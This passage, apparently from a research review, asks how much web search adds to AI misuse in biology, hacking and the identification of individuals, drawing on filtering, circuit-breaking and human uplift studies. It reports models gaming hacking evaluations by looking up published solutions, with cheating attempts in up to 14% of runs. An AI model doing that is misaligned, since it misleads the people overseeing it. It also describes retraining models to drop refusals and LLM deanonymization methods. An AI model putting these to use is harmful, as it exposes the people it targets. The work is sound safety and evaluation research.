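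Some tasks remain difficult after the model has found the right document. Laurent and colleagues asked models to explain why expert panels had excluded particular studies from systematic reviews, which are formal surveys of the evidence on a medical question. Each question names the study, so finding it is easy, but the model then has to notice a weakness in the study's design.

Together, these results suggest that search helps a knowledgeable model mainly with details that appear in very few places, such as a single paper, a supplementary file or a database entry. It adds less on widely published facts, which the model probably knows already, and on troubleshooting, where the answer may not be written down. How much this matters for misuse depends on which kind of question a person is stuck on. Written tests can't settle that, but trials with people come closer. In one by Scale Labs and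 several partners, novices with AI outperformed an internet-only group on biology tasks done at a computer.

### Models trained without the knowledge

All the models discussed so far were trained on a great deal of biology. To see what happens without that training, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. A developer might do this to make an open-weight model safer, because users can easily remove a model's tendency to refuse but can't so easily add knowledge that was left out of its training data.

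The filter first checked each document against a list of technical terms. Documents that contained at least two of the terms went to a small classifier trained to tell worrying documents from harmless ones. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded all of these documents, which removed 8 to 9% of the total. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge and common sense.

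Measuring what the models did not know was difficult. The researchers used the biology questions from WMDP, the published test that OpenAI had used for deep research, and found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others, and on that version the filtered models scored about at chance. The original test's weakness also affects OpenAI's WMDP scores, since a model can answer some of the questions correctly without knowledge or search.

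The missing knowledge was hard to restore by training. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models further on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, and the models still resisted relearning better than those with safeguards added after training. They point out that this is not much training in absolute terms. They think finding good text to train on may be the bigger obstacle for an attacker, and note that the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce.

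Retrieval avoids that obstacle. The researchers tested this with the 1,000 multiple-choice questions, described earlier, that an AI model had written from the abstracts of biology papers. In the closed-book version, the model being tested received only the question, while in the open-book version it also received the abstract containing the answer. The filtered models did well on the open-book version, as did the unfiltered model.

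Filtering fails here because it removes facts but leaves the ability to read. The filtered models still trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of other text and learned from it how to match a question to the relevant sentence in a passage. That skill works on a paper about viruses much as it does on a recipe or a news report. A developer could weaken it only by making the model worse at reading in general, which would ruin the model for ordinary users.

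The open-book test was easier than a real task, though, because the researchers supplied the right abstract every time. In the earlier notation, the result is like S(O,r) with a search system that always returns the right document. A real search would return some irrelevant documents and miss some useful ones, and a real task would require the user to combine many passages and notice which were wrong. The models were also small and had not been trained as assistants. The test therefore shows that filtering does not stop a model from using a document it receives, but not that a filtered model with ordinary search would be as capable as an unfiltered one.

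### What circuit-breaking adds

O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit-breaking, a safeguard that developers apply after the main training. Developers show the model examples of harmful and harmless text and adjust it so that harmful text produces scrambled internal signals, while harmless text produces the same signals as before. Circuit-breaking can work even when the information comes from outside the model, because it affects how the model processes a subject, whereas filtering affects what the model has stored.

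In the open-book test, filtered models with circuit-breaking often failed to answer correctly even though the passage contained the answer. Filtering and circuit-breaking therefore cover different weaknesses, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend using them together.

Circuit-breaking covers retrieved documents, but it doesn't last in an open-weight model. It quickly lost its effect when the researchers trained the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons, as many legitimate users might do. Filtering survived the same training but does not cover retrieved documents. None of the combinations tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the relevant text.

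A company that runs its own model has less of this problem, because users can retrain the model only on the company's terms. For hosted products, circuit-breaking could be a reasonable way to limit what a model does with dangerous search results. The experiment is weaker evidence of how circuit-breaking would perform in a large model with live web search, where results mix harmful and harmless material and legitimate researchers also need answers.

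### Halving the data compared with removing it

OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the gpt-oss training text and also cut several biology datasets to about half their usual share. To check the effect of the halving, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model with similar general ability whose training text had not been reduced in this way. After they trained both models to stop refusing, the models performed about equally well on biology, so halving the data had made little difference.

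This does not contradict the results of O'Brien and colleagues, because removing half the documents on a subject is much milder than removing all of them. Suppose that 40 documents in the training text mention a certain fact. If a developer discards half of them at random, the 20 or so that remain may be enough for the model to learn the fact, but if the developer finds and discards all 40, the model has nothing to learn it from. Important scientific facts do tend to appear in many places, in papers, textbooks, reviews and news stories.

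The comparison is also limited because gpt-oss and o4-mini are different models, and some other difference in their training could have hidden an effect of the missing data. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might gain something by putting the filtered documents back, since many harmful capabilities depend more on knowledge of the world than on reasoning, but they did not test this.

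Because gpt-oss had biology knowledge that the strictly filtered models lacked, its results can't be used to predict how much browsing would add to a model without that knowledge. The open-book test suggests that it could add a great deal.

### Newer work on filtering

Later research has looked for more precise ways to remove a subject. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that models can learn a great deal from short stretches of text inside otherwise harmless documents. Filtering out whole documents to catch those stretches discards a lot of useful material, so the researchers removed individual words and word fragments instead. They could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they tested the method by removing medical knowledge while trying to preserve general biology.

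*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests another approach, which concentrates a subject in one part of the model during training and then deletes that part. The researchers tried this with biology in a model trained on Wikipedia and measured how many steps of further training it took to restore the knowledge. It took 350 steps, the same as with a strict filter that also removed neighboring subjects such as medicine and chemistry. With a weaker filter that removed only articles labeled as biology, it took 325.

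Both methods act on stored knowledge, so neither has an obvious advantage over ordinary filtering once a search tool supplies the missing text. They may make filtering cheaper or less damaging to the model's knowledge of related subjects, which would make developers more willing to use it.

Filtering may also become more effective as models grow. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites tests by Rathi and Radford on language models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in larger models. The paper leaves open whether the same holds for protein models, which learn from biological sequences instead of text.

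If the trend continues at the size of today's leading open-weight models, filtering could leave a large gap between how well such a model handles a removed subject without a document and how well it does with one. The gap might widen both because performance without a document gets worse and because larger models are generally better at using documents. Search would then matter more for a filtered open-weight model than for any of the hosted models tested here, and the protection from filtering would depend largely on how easily users could find the right documents.

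## Hacking and the targeting of individuals: when current information matters

Biology changes slowly enough that a model can learn most of it in training. Some other harmful tasks depend on facts that no model is likely to have learned, because they are too new or concern one person or organization.

A task can depend heavily on current information but hardly at all on web search, because the information can come from other sources. For example, an intruder can learn what software a server runs from the server itself, and someone looking for an unknown flaw can read the program's code.

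| Task | What the model may not know | Where that information is |
|---|---|---|
| Solving a hacking puzzle | How this particular system is built | In the puzzle itself |
| Exploiting a newly disclosed flaw | That the flaw exists, and what it is | In a public description |
| Finding an unknown flaw | Where the flaw is | In the software or network under attack |
| Identifying the person behind an account | Who the person is | In their posts and in profiles elsewhere |
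| Writing a scam email for one person | The person's job, contacts and interests | Mostly on public web pages |

### Hacking competitions with browsing on and off

Developers often test hacking ability with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to recover a hidden piece of text called the flag. OpenAI ran its deep research agent on more than 100 published challenges, with and without browsing. The agent had a computer with common security tools, and in the main results a challenge counted as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. OpenAI checked that every challenge could be solved without browsing.

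| Level | Best of 12, no browsing | Best of 12, browsing | Single attempt, browsing | Single attempt, browsing, contaminated runs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 82% | 92% | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| Collegiate | 55% | 91% | 56.8% | 39% |
| Professional | 47% | 70% | 29.6% | 17.7% |

The 23-point gain on professional challenges is far larger than any of the browsing gains OpenAI measured in biology. But competitors often publish their solutions after a competition, and OpenAI found many runs in which the model had read crucial steps, or the flag itself, in a write-up of the same challenge. An attacker facing a new system would not have such a write-up.

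OpenAI then removed the runs in which the model had found hints or solutions, and compared single attempts because some challenges no longer had 12 valid runs. The professional score fell from 29.6% to 17.7%, and the scores with and without browsing were now within each other's margin of error. OpenAI concluded that the gain came mainly from contamination.

Counting the best of 12 attempts makes this kind of leak look especially valuable. Suppose a model cannot solve a challenge on its own but has a 10% chance of coming across the published solution on each attempt. Its chance of succeeding at least once in 12 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%.

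OpenAI's correction could slightly understate how much browsing helps, because the model might have succeeded in some of the removed runs without the hint. A small real gain could also fall within the margin of error. Even so, the apparent gain seems to come mostly from contamination.

Wallace and colleagues tried to prevent the problem. They trained gpt-oss further on 264 hacking challenges, with a web browser available, and blocked every site they could identify that held solutions or source code for the challenges. They also blocked pages that contained a challenge's flag or, in most cases, its name. They saw no cheating through the browser, but the model also used it very little. According to an automated classifier, the trained model did not try to browse in 74% of runs, and browsing turned up information that helped it make progress only 4% of the time.

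The likely reason is that the model misjudged how long commands would take, mishandled its tools, and gave up on promising approaches too soon, and better search would not fix any of these problems. Removing refusals could not help either, since the original gpt-oss never refused these tasks. The extra training raised the score on professional challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss scored higher than o3.

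The 4% figure may be somewhat low, because blocking whole sites can hide general explanations of a technique along with the solutions. Capture-the-flag challenges also omit some of the work an attacker might want search for. The player knows that a weakness exists and usually gets a hint about it, whereas a real attacker first has to choose a target from many organizations and systems.

Leaked solutions do not always have such a large effect. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reviewed its records of 40 challenges and found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a challenge by looking up a published solution. It found one such case for o3 and none for the other models. The models had fetched the pages with ordinary programming tools, so switching off a search tool does not guarantee a fair comparison if the model still has an internet connection.

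The problem has continued with newer models. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists searching the internet for solutions among the common shortcuts that models attempted in its hacking tests in 2026. The Decoder, a news site, reports that rates of attempted cheating of all kinds ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI reviews the records by hand before it publishes scores, so these attempts should not have inflated its results.

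### Newly disclosed flaws

A published solution spoils a test of whether a model can break into an unfamiliar system. But in a real attack, search can help the attacker by finding information about flaws that are already public.

Publicly known flaws remain useful to attackers because the owners of affected machines take time to install fixes. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw in the open-source code that most server firmware is built on. Anthropic found the flaw with the help of an internal research model and contributed to the fix, but warned in late November that the fix could take months to reach machines in use. A model whose training ended in the summer would have no information about the announcement unless someone supplied it.

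Such a description can greatly increase a model's success at exploiting flaws. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on 15 real flaws in open-source software, which they reproduced on isolated machines. They gave it a set of tools and up to five attempts at each flaw. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) when it had the public description, but only one (7%) without it.

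Eleven of the flaws were newer than GPT-4's training text, so GPT-4 could not have learned about them in training. It exploited nine of the eleven when it had the description. One of the two failures involved a detailed description written in Chinese, which may have confused a system with English instructions.

The 80-point difference, however, came from the description rather than from browsing. The researchers gave GPT-4 the right description, much as O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models the right abstract. GPT-4 also had web search, apparently in both versions of the test, but search did not make up for the missing description, and it is of limited use to a model that doesn't know which flaw to look up. Without the description, GPT-4 identified the correct flaw in a third of cases but could exploit only one of the flaws it had identified.

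Even with the description, the weaker models (GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models) all scored 0%. Fang and colleagues thought these models were much worse at using tools. Better search would not have helped the open-weight models on this test in 2024.

The attacks were already cheap. An attempt with GPT-4 cost $3.52 on average and succeeded 40% of the time, so each success cost about $8.80. Fang and colleagues estimated that a human expert would cost $25, assuming half an hour of work at $50 an hour. They meant these figures only as a rough guide.

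Descriptions of known flaws are easy to find in public databases, which publish them to help defenders keep their software up to date. A self-hosted user does not need a hosted product's search to read them. Better search might still help the user find technical discussion elsewhere, since many disclosures do not explain how to exploit the flaw. The experiment did not measure how much this would help.

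### Finding flaws without a description

The 7% score is no longer a good guide to what models can do without a description. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a follow-up by the same research group in which teams of AI agents exploited unpublished flaws. The leading models of 2026 have gone much further.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, so it built a second version from 20 serious flaws in a web browser component, all disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra reportedly scored 39.0% on this version. Contamination may explain part of the difference, but the newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit.

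During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by experts, it also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI therefore rated the model "Critical", the highest cybersecurity risk level in its framework, and restricted access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

Irregular, an outside security company, reached a slightly more cautious conclusion than OpenAI. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on every task in vulnerability research and exploitation, compared with 85% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks against fully hardened targets. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI and Irregular tested different systems and "hardened" can cover a wide range of defenses.

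AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test of whether models could break into a whole simulated company network, which had stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke in without human help in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The conditions favored the models, because AISI had switched off their safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave them a head start.

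These results do not show how much web access contributed. Evaluators now often allow it on purpose. In a different exercise in 2026, AISI gave models access to the open internet because a capable human attacker would have it. Zero Energy had no planned route into the network, so the models could not have found one described online. At most, the web could have given them general information about software and techniques.

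As models become better at finding flaws themselves, they depend less on published descriptions. Known flaws are still easier to exploit than unknown ones, so attackers will probably keep using both. But the ability to find new flaws comes mostly from the model, so a self-hosted user cannot get it by paying for better search.

Open-weight models have been catching up with closed models at hacking. In the summer of 2026, AISI found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI cautioned that this does not predict whether open-weight models will match more recent jumps in ability, such as those of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were both released before Astra.

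### Linking anonymous accounts to people

Finding out who is behind an anonymous account is a different kind of problem because the answer depends on facts about one person. Model skill still matters, but the model also needs a source for those facts.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested this with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had publicly linked their accounts to LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each user's activity, then asked a model with web search to identify the person. It named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for most of the rest. When it named someone, it was right 90% of the time.

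Each profile cost between $1 and $4 to investigate, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct identification. The researchers estimate that the same work could take a human investigator hours. They think the models mostly use clues that a skilled investigator would also recognize, so the main change is in cost.

The model did worse on other groups. It identified 25% to 52% of the people in two smaller sets of Reddit users, and 72% to 90% of the names it gave were correct. It also identified 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews about their use of AI. That result is less certain because the researchers had to judge the matches by hand.

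People who link their accounts publicly are probably easier to identify than people who are trying to hide, so the 67% figure is likely too high for most anonymous users. The amount a person posts also makes a large difference. In a separate test, the researchers took Reddit users who discussed films, split each user's activity into two artificial accounts, and tried to match them. At 90% precision, meaning nine out of ten proposed matches were correct, they matched 3.1% of users whose two accounts had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

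Lermen and colleagues could not tell how much of the web-search result came from the model and how much from the search engine. They also ran experiments without web search, which come closer to separating the two. In one, they tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts in a stored collection of about 89,000 Hacker News users.

| Method | Profiles matched at 90% precision | Profiles matched at 99% precision |
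|---|---|---|
| Older statistical method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Retrieval alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Retrieval, with a model judging the candidates | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The last two rows use the same collection and retrieval system. Adding a model to judge the candidates doubled the number of matches at 90% precision and raised it tenfold at 99%. Good retrieval was therefore necessary but far from sufficient, at least for an attacker who wants to avoid naming the wrong person.

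The experiment shows that live web search is not essential for this task, but it leaves open whether a self-hosted user would do as well, because the researchers used hosted models to judge the candidates. The models may also have seen some of the forum posts in training. The researchers doubt that memory explains the results, since giving the model more time to reason improved them.

A stored collection has another limitation, which is that it may not contain the person at all. Every LinkedIn profile in the experiment had a match among the 89,000 accounts, but a real attacker could not count on that. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for how missing people affect precision:

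precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of targets who are in the collection. T is the share of those targets whom the system matches correctly, and W is the share whom it matches to someone else. F is the share of targets outside the collection for whom it still proposes a match. As an invented example, suppose T is 60% and W and F are both 5%. If every target is in the collection, precision is 0.60/0.65, or about 92%. If only one in ten is, precision falls to 0.06/0.11, or about 55%, so almost half of the proposed matches are wrong.

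An attacker can respond by accepting only the most confident matches. In another test on Reddit accounts, the researchers calculated that even if only one target in 10,000 had a match, the system could find about 9% of those who did, at 90% precision. Live web search covers far more people than most stored collections, so a good search index could give hosted products an advantage here.

For someone without live search, the main obstacle is obtaining the data. Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites could make these attacks harder by limiting automated collection and bulk exports of user data.

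### Profiling people and tailored phishing

Phishing messages trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Spear phishing messages are written for one person and usually require a few facts about them, such as their employer or current project. A model is unlikely to contain these facts about a private individual, but many people publish them about themselves.

Lermen and colleagues describe an experiment by Heiding and colleagues in which AI agents compiled profiles of people from public information and used the profiles to write messages containing links. The profiles were comprehensive for 88% of the targets, and people clicked the links about as often as those in messages written by human experts.

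This is evidence that a model can do the whole job, including the research, but it is weaker evidence about the value of hosted search. The experts could presumably find the same kinds of facts by hand, so an equal click rate suggests that the model saves time and money more than it provides information that was previously out of reach. A test of search's contribution would compare tailored messages with messages the same model wrote without looking anything up.

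OpenAI's tests of deep research give some idea of how much search can improve a model's knowledge of people. On PersonQA, which covers 18 categories of facts about people, deep research answered 86% of questions correctly, compared with 55% for o1 and 50% for GPT-4o. These are different models, so the 31-point lead over o1 does not measure the effect of browsing. But OpenAI noticed that some of the agent's answers were marked wrong because they were more current than the answer key. For instance, it might list more children for a well-known person than the key did.

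PersonQA does not measure how well the agent can find a private person. OpenAI's main concern was that an agent could gather facts, such as addresses, relatives and past activities, that reveal far more together than separately. One outside tester used deep research to identify the social media accounts and communication channels of a group with a history of promoting violence.

Developers also publish reports on how attackers have used their products. Wallace and colleagues cite two from OpenAI as evidence that people have used language models to write phishing messages and attack code. These reports show that misuse happens, but they are a poor way to compare hosted search with the alternatives. A company can see only what happens on its own service, so its reports will not include attackers who run their own models. Even a complete record of an attacker's searches would not show whether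 the attacker could have found the same pages with an ordinary search engine.

### Is hosted search what these tasks need?

Tasks aimed at individuals seem to depend on search the most, because even a model with better general knowledge won't know where a private person works today. Attacks on newly disclosed flaws depend on finding the right document, but that document is usually free and easy to reach. Hacking puzzles and the discovery of new flaws depend mainly on the model's skill, and the best measurements show that browsing helps little with the puzzles.

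None of these experiments tested the same model with both hosted and self-hosted search, so the advantage of hosted search is unknown. It is probably very small for finding public descriptions of flaws. It could be larger for identifying people, since an index that covers more of the web will include more of the people an attacker might look for.

Hosted products also have restrictions that matter more for this task than for most. OpenAI trained deep research to refuse requests for private information, such as a person's home address, even when the information is online. On two sets of test requests, the released version followed OpenAI's rules on personal data 96% and 98% of the time, compared with 69% and 78% for a version that OpenAI called "rails free". The safeguards are incomplete. Lermen and colleagues identified people with commercially available models, although in the test on scientists'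 interviews the model refused or gave no name in 22 of 33 cases. For someone trying to find a victim, an open-weight model with ordinary search and no refusals could be more useful than a hosted product with a better index.

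## Trials of people with AI against people with only the internet

Most of the scores so far come from models working alone, but misuse depends on what a person can do with a model. Several groups have measured uplift in biology by comparing volunteers who had an AI model and the internet with volunteers who had only the internet.

These trials help test the view that search engines already supply the dangerous information. If they did so in practice as well as in principle, people with AI and people with only the internet would do about equally well.

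In 2024, RAND found no significant difference between the attack plans of teams with only the internet and teams that also had a language model from 2023. In OpenAI's trial that year, with 50 biology experts and 50 students, people with GPT-4 scored slightly higher, but the differences were not significant either.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which the research nonprofit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the safety filters that normally screen conversations. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked, including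 the AI summaries that search engines put above their results.

Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that used low-risk materials and resembled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, so participants had to work out the methods and choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks.

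| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people in the AI group and five in the internet-only group completed the core tasks. A statistical test showed no sign of an advantage from AI (P = 0.759).

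The AI group did better on the smaller measures. It was ahead on four of the five tasks and at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and it succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The difference in success at growing cells was just short of statistical significance among all participants (P = 0.059) but was significant among those who attended nearly every session.

Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 models did not substantially increase completion but probably gave a modest benefit. Pooling the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). They added this analysis because so few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the measure they had chosen in advance, but it is still evidence against a very large effect.

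AI seems to have helped most with growing cells, which more than half of the internet-only group managed without it. Fewer than one in five of that group assembled the DNA, and the AI group did no better at that step. Help with an easier step does little to raise the completion rate when almost everyone fails a harder one.

### Objections to the laboratory result

The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit from AI on such difficult tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and outside experts and forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

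The models are also old. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, according to one of its researchers, writing for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the participants' conversations and finds that the models often gave incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA. It also reports that advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. Only another laboratory trial could show whether a novice with a 2026 model would complete more of the work.

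Novices also do not represent everyone who might misuse a model. McCaslin and colleagues warn that uplift could depend on many user characteristics that researchers do not yet understand well. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, while organized groups can pool skills and equipment to turn that information into practical results. Someone who already has laboratory skills might therefore benefit more than these participants did.

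Some of the shortfall may come from how people used the models. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. But participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, so encouraging heavier use might not have changed the results much.

Smaller laboratory trials add little evidence. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) compared people using only the internet with people who also had ChatGPT o1, but it had too few participants for a statistically significant result. Anthropic's 2024 pilot, with eight participants, found no uplift, and even the people with only the internet did surprisingly well on its fairly basic tasks.

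The METR post proposes running large trials perhaps twice a year, since they take too long to fit between finishing a model and releasing it. This schedule would work for hosted products, whose developers can tighten safeguards after a bad result, but not for open-weight models, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

### Answering questions at a desk

The results are very different when the work consists of questions, written answers and code. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by Scale AI and SecureBio, gave novices eight sets of difficult biology tasks with time limits of up to 13 hours. With AI, average accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%.

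The paper describes the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. At 5% accuracy the odds are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.22, or an accuracy of roughly 18%, which is about three and a half times as high as 5%.

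On a test of practical virology, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts using the internet scored 22.2%. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 41.3% with AI and 10.4% without it, while experts scored 31.0%. In molecular biology, experts scored higher than novices with AI, at 32.5% against 25.3%.

The study has weaknesses. The results for six of the eight task sets came from just ten people, who had no background in science or biology research and alternated between working with and without AI. A few participants found questions from two published tests online. But the gap is large and appears on seven of the eight sets, so these weaknesses alone are unlikely to explain it.

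The internet-only group had up to an hour and a half for each virology question and still got about 19 out of 20 wrong. This is strong evidence that access to a search engine is not enough. Even if the answers were online, these people could not find or recognize them, and the argument that a person could search directly does not account for that.

### Planning an attack on paper

In other trials, people write a plan that experts then grade. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. People with Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher, and their plans contained far fewer critical failures.

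Anthropic's later system cards report trials with biologists who have PhDs. In a trial of Claude Opus 4.5, access to the model improved results on a virus-related planning task 1.97-fold. In a 2026 trial with 33 participants, people with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 and people with only the internet scored 0.37, but even the best plans were not fully workable.

Amazon's results are less alarming. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested a pre-release model with 527 novices across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios and found material uplift only in the radiological one. After Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer crossed the threshold when the researchers retested it.

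They counted uplift as "material" only if the improvement was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised one they had written without AI. Anthropic and Amazon also used different models, tasks and scoring, so their results for biology don't necessarily conflict.

### Why the desk and laboratory results differ

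The Active Site trial and the Scale AI and SecureBio study had different results partly because their tasks differed. Newer models can't explain the difference, because both used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

A desk task requires only the right answer, but laboratory work also requires carrying out the procedure without contaminating or killing the cells. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because a video can show movements that are hard to describe in text.

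Participants in desk trials also start with a question in which an expert has already identified the problem and described it in the right technical terms, so a novice can pass that description to the model. In the laboratory, a novice with a dish of dying cells has to notice that something is wrong and work out what to ask. Hong and colleagues suggest this is one reason models' high scores on expert-written questions overstate their value to novices.

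Wrong advice also does more harm in a laboratory than on a written test, because it can waste days and spoil later steps rather than lose a single question. The AI group requested its first materials for assembling DNA sooner than the internet-only group, but was no quicker to request the right ones.

Better search would probably not have fixed that problem. Participants had to choose among pieces of DNA that the researchers had supplied for the trial, so a web page was unlikely to contain the answer. The models needed to analyze the sequences correctly.

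The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against directly comparing uplift figures from such different settings. It recommends measuring several stages separately: finding information, planning, troubleshooting, carrying out the work and recovering from failure. Search is most likely to matter in the first three.

### Was it the model's knowledge or its search?

None of these trials shows how the AI helped. If a novice gets a question right only with AI, the model may have recalled the answer from training, found it with its own search tool, or explained a page that the novice had found but not understood. Comparing AI plus internet with internet alone gives the same result in each case.

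It is often unclear whether the models could search at all.

| Trial | AI available | Was the model's own search on? |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Hosted models from three companies | Not specified |
| Zhang and colleagues | Several hosted models and Gemini Deep Research, a search agent | Yes for Deep Research, not specified for the rest |
| Anthropic, 2025 planning trials | Claude without safeguards | Not specified |
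| Gupta and colleagues | Amazon's pre-release model | Not specified |

Participants in the Scale AI and SecureBio study used Deep Research in 37.5% of the tasks they did with AI, at most once an hour. Comparing those tasks with the others would not isolate the effect of search, because participants decided when to use Deep Research and may have saved it for the hardest questions.

In that study, models working alone also often beat novices who had both the models and the internet. In molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% alone, compared with 25.3% for the novices with AI. The models answered these questions from a simple prompt, apparently without a search tool. This is indirect evidence that their stored knowledge and reasoning were more than enough to account for the novices' gain, and that the novices did not get the full benefit of either.

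The second result comes from the one task set on which AI made no clear difference. The researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper for a long virology task, and people with AI scored 53.4%, compared with 58.2% for people without it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper removed most of the model's advantage, because participants no longer had to find the right source. This fits the idea that much of AI's value lies in finding information, but it doesn't show that a search tool was responsible, since a model can also supply information from memory. Only about 15 people did the task, and an error in their instructions complicated the scoring.

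### A four-group trial

A better test would vary the model and its search separately. Researchers would randomly assign people to a strong or a weak model, with the model's search tool on or off. Everyone would keep ordinary web search, as a real user would. Write P for the share of people who succeed in each group:

effect of search with the strong model = P(strong, on) − P(strong, off)

effect of search with the weak model = P(weak, on) − P(weak, off)

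If search raises success more with the weak model than with the strong one, it partly makes up for the knowledge the weak model lacks. If the gain is larger with the strong model, that model makes better use of search. In an invented example, search raises success from 30% to 34% with the strong model and from 12% to 26% with the weak one. The gap between the models would shrink from 18 percentage points to 8, and an open-weight model with search would be much closer to a hosted product than its score without search suggests.

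A weak model usually reasons less well and knows less, so this design would still mix the effects of reasoning and knowledge. Using two versions of one model, one of them trained without the relevant biology, would separate them better. The researchers would also have to decide whether people could paste web pages into a model whose search was off. Allowing it seems more realistic, and the trial would then measure what automatic search adds for someone who can find and paste pages by hand. A fifth group with only the internet would show the total uplift.

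None of the trials above used this design, and no other published trial is known to have used it. One obstacle is the number of people needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 20% to 30%, a trial needs about 290 people on each side of the comparison. Four groups of 145 would be enough to measure the average effect of search, since half of all participants would have it. Those 580 or so people would be nearly four times as many as in the Active Site trial, which cost $1.9 million. Testing whether search helps one model 10 points more than the other would take about four times as many people as that. A desk version would be far cheaper, especially if each person worked under all four conditions on different questions.

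Even this trial would only compare search with no search. To measure the advantage of hosted products, researchers would also need to give some participants the same model with the kind of search a self-hosted user can buy or build.

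## Buying search: commercial services open to self-hosted users

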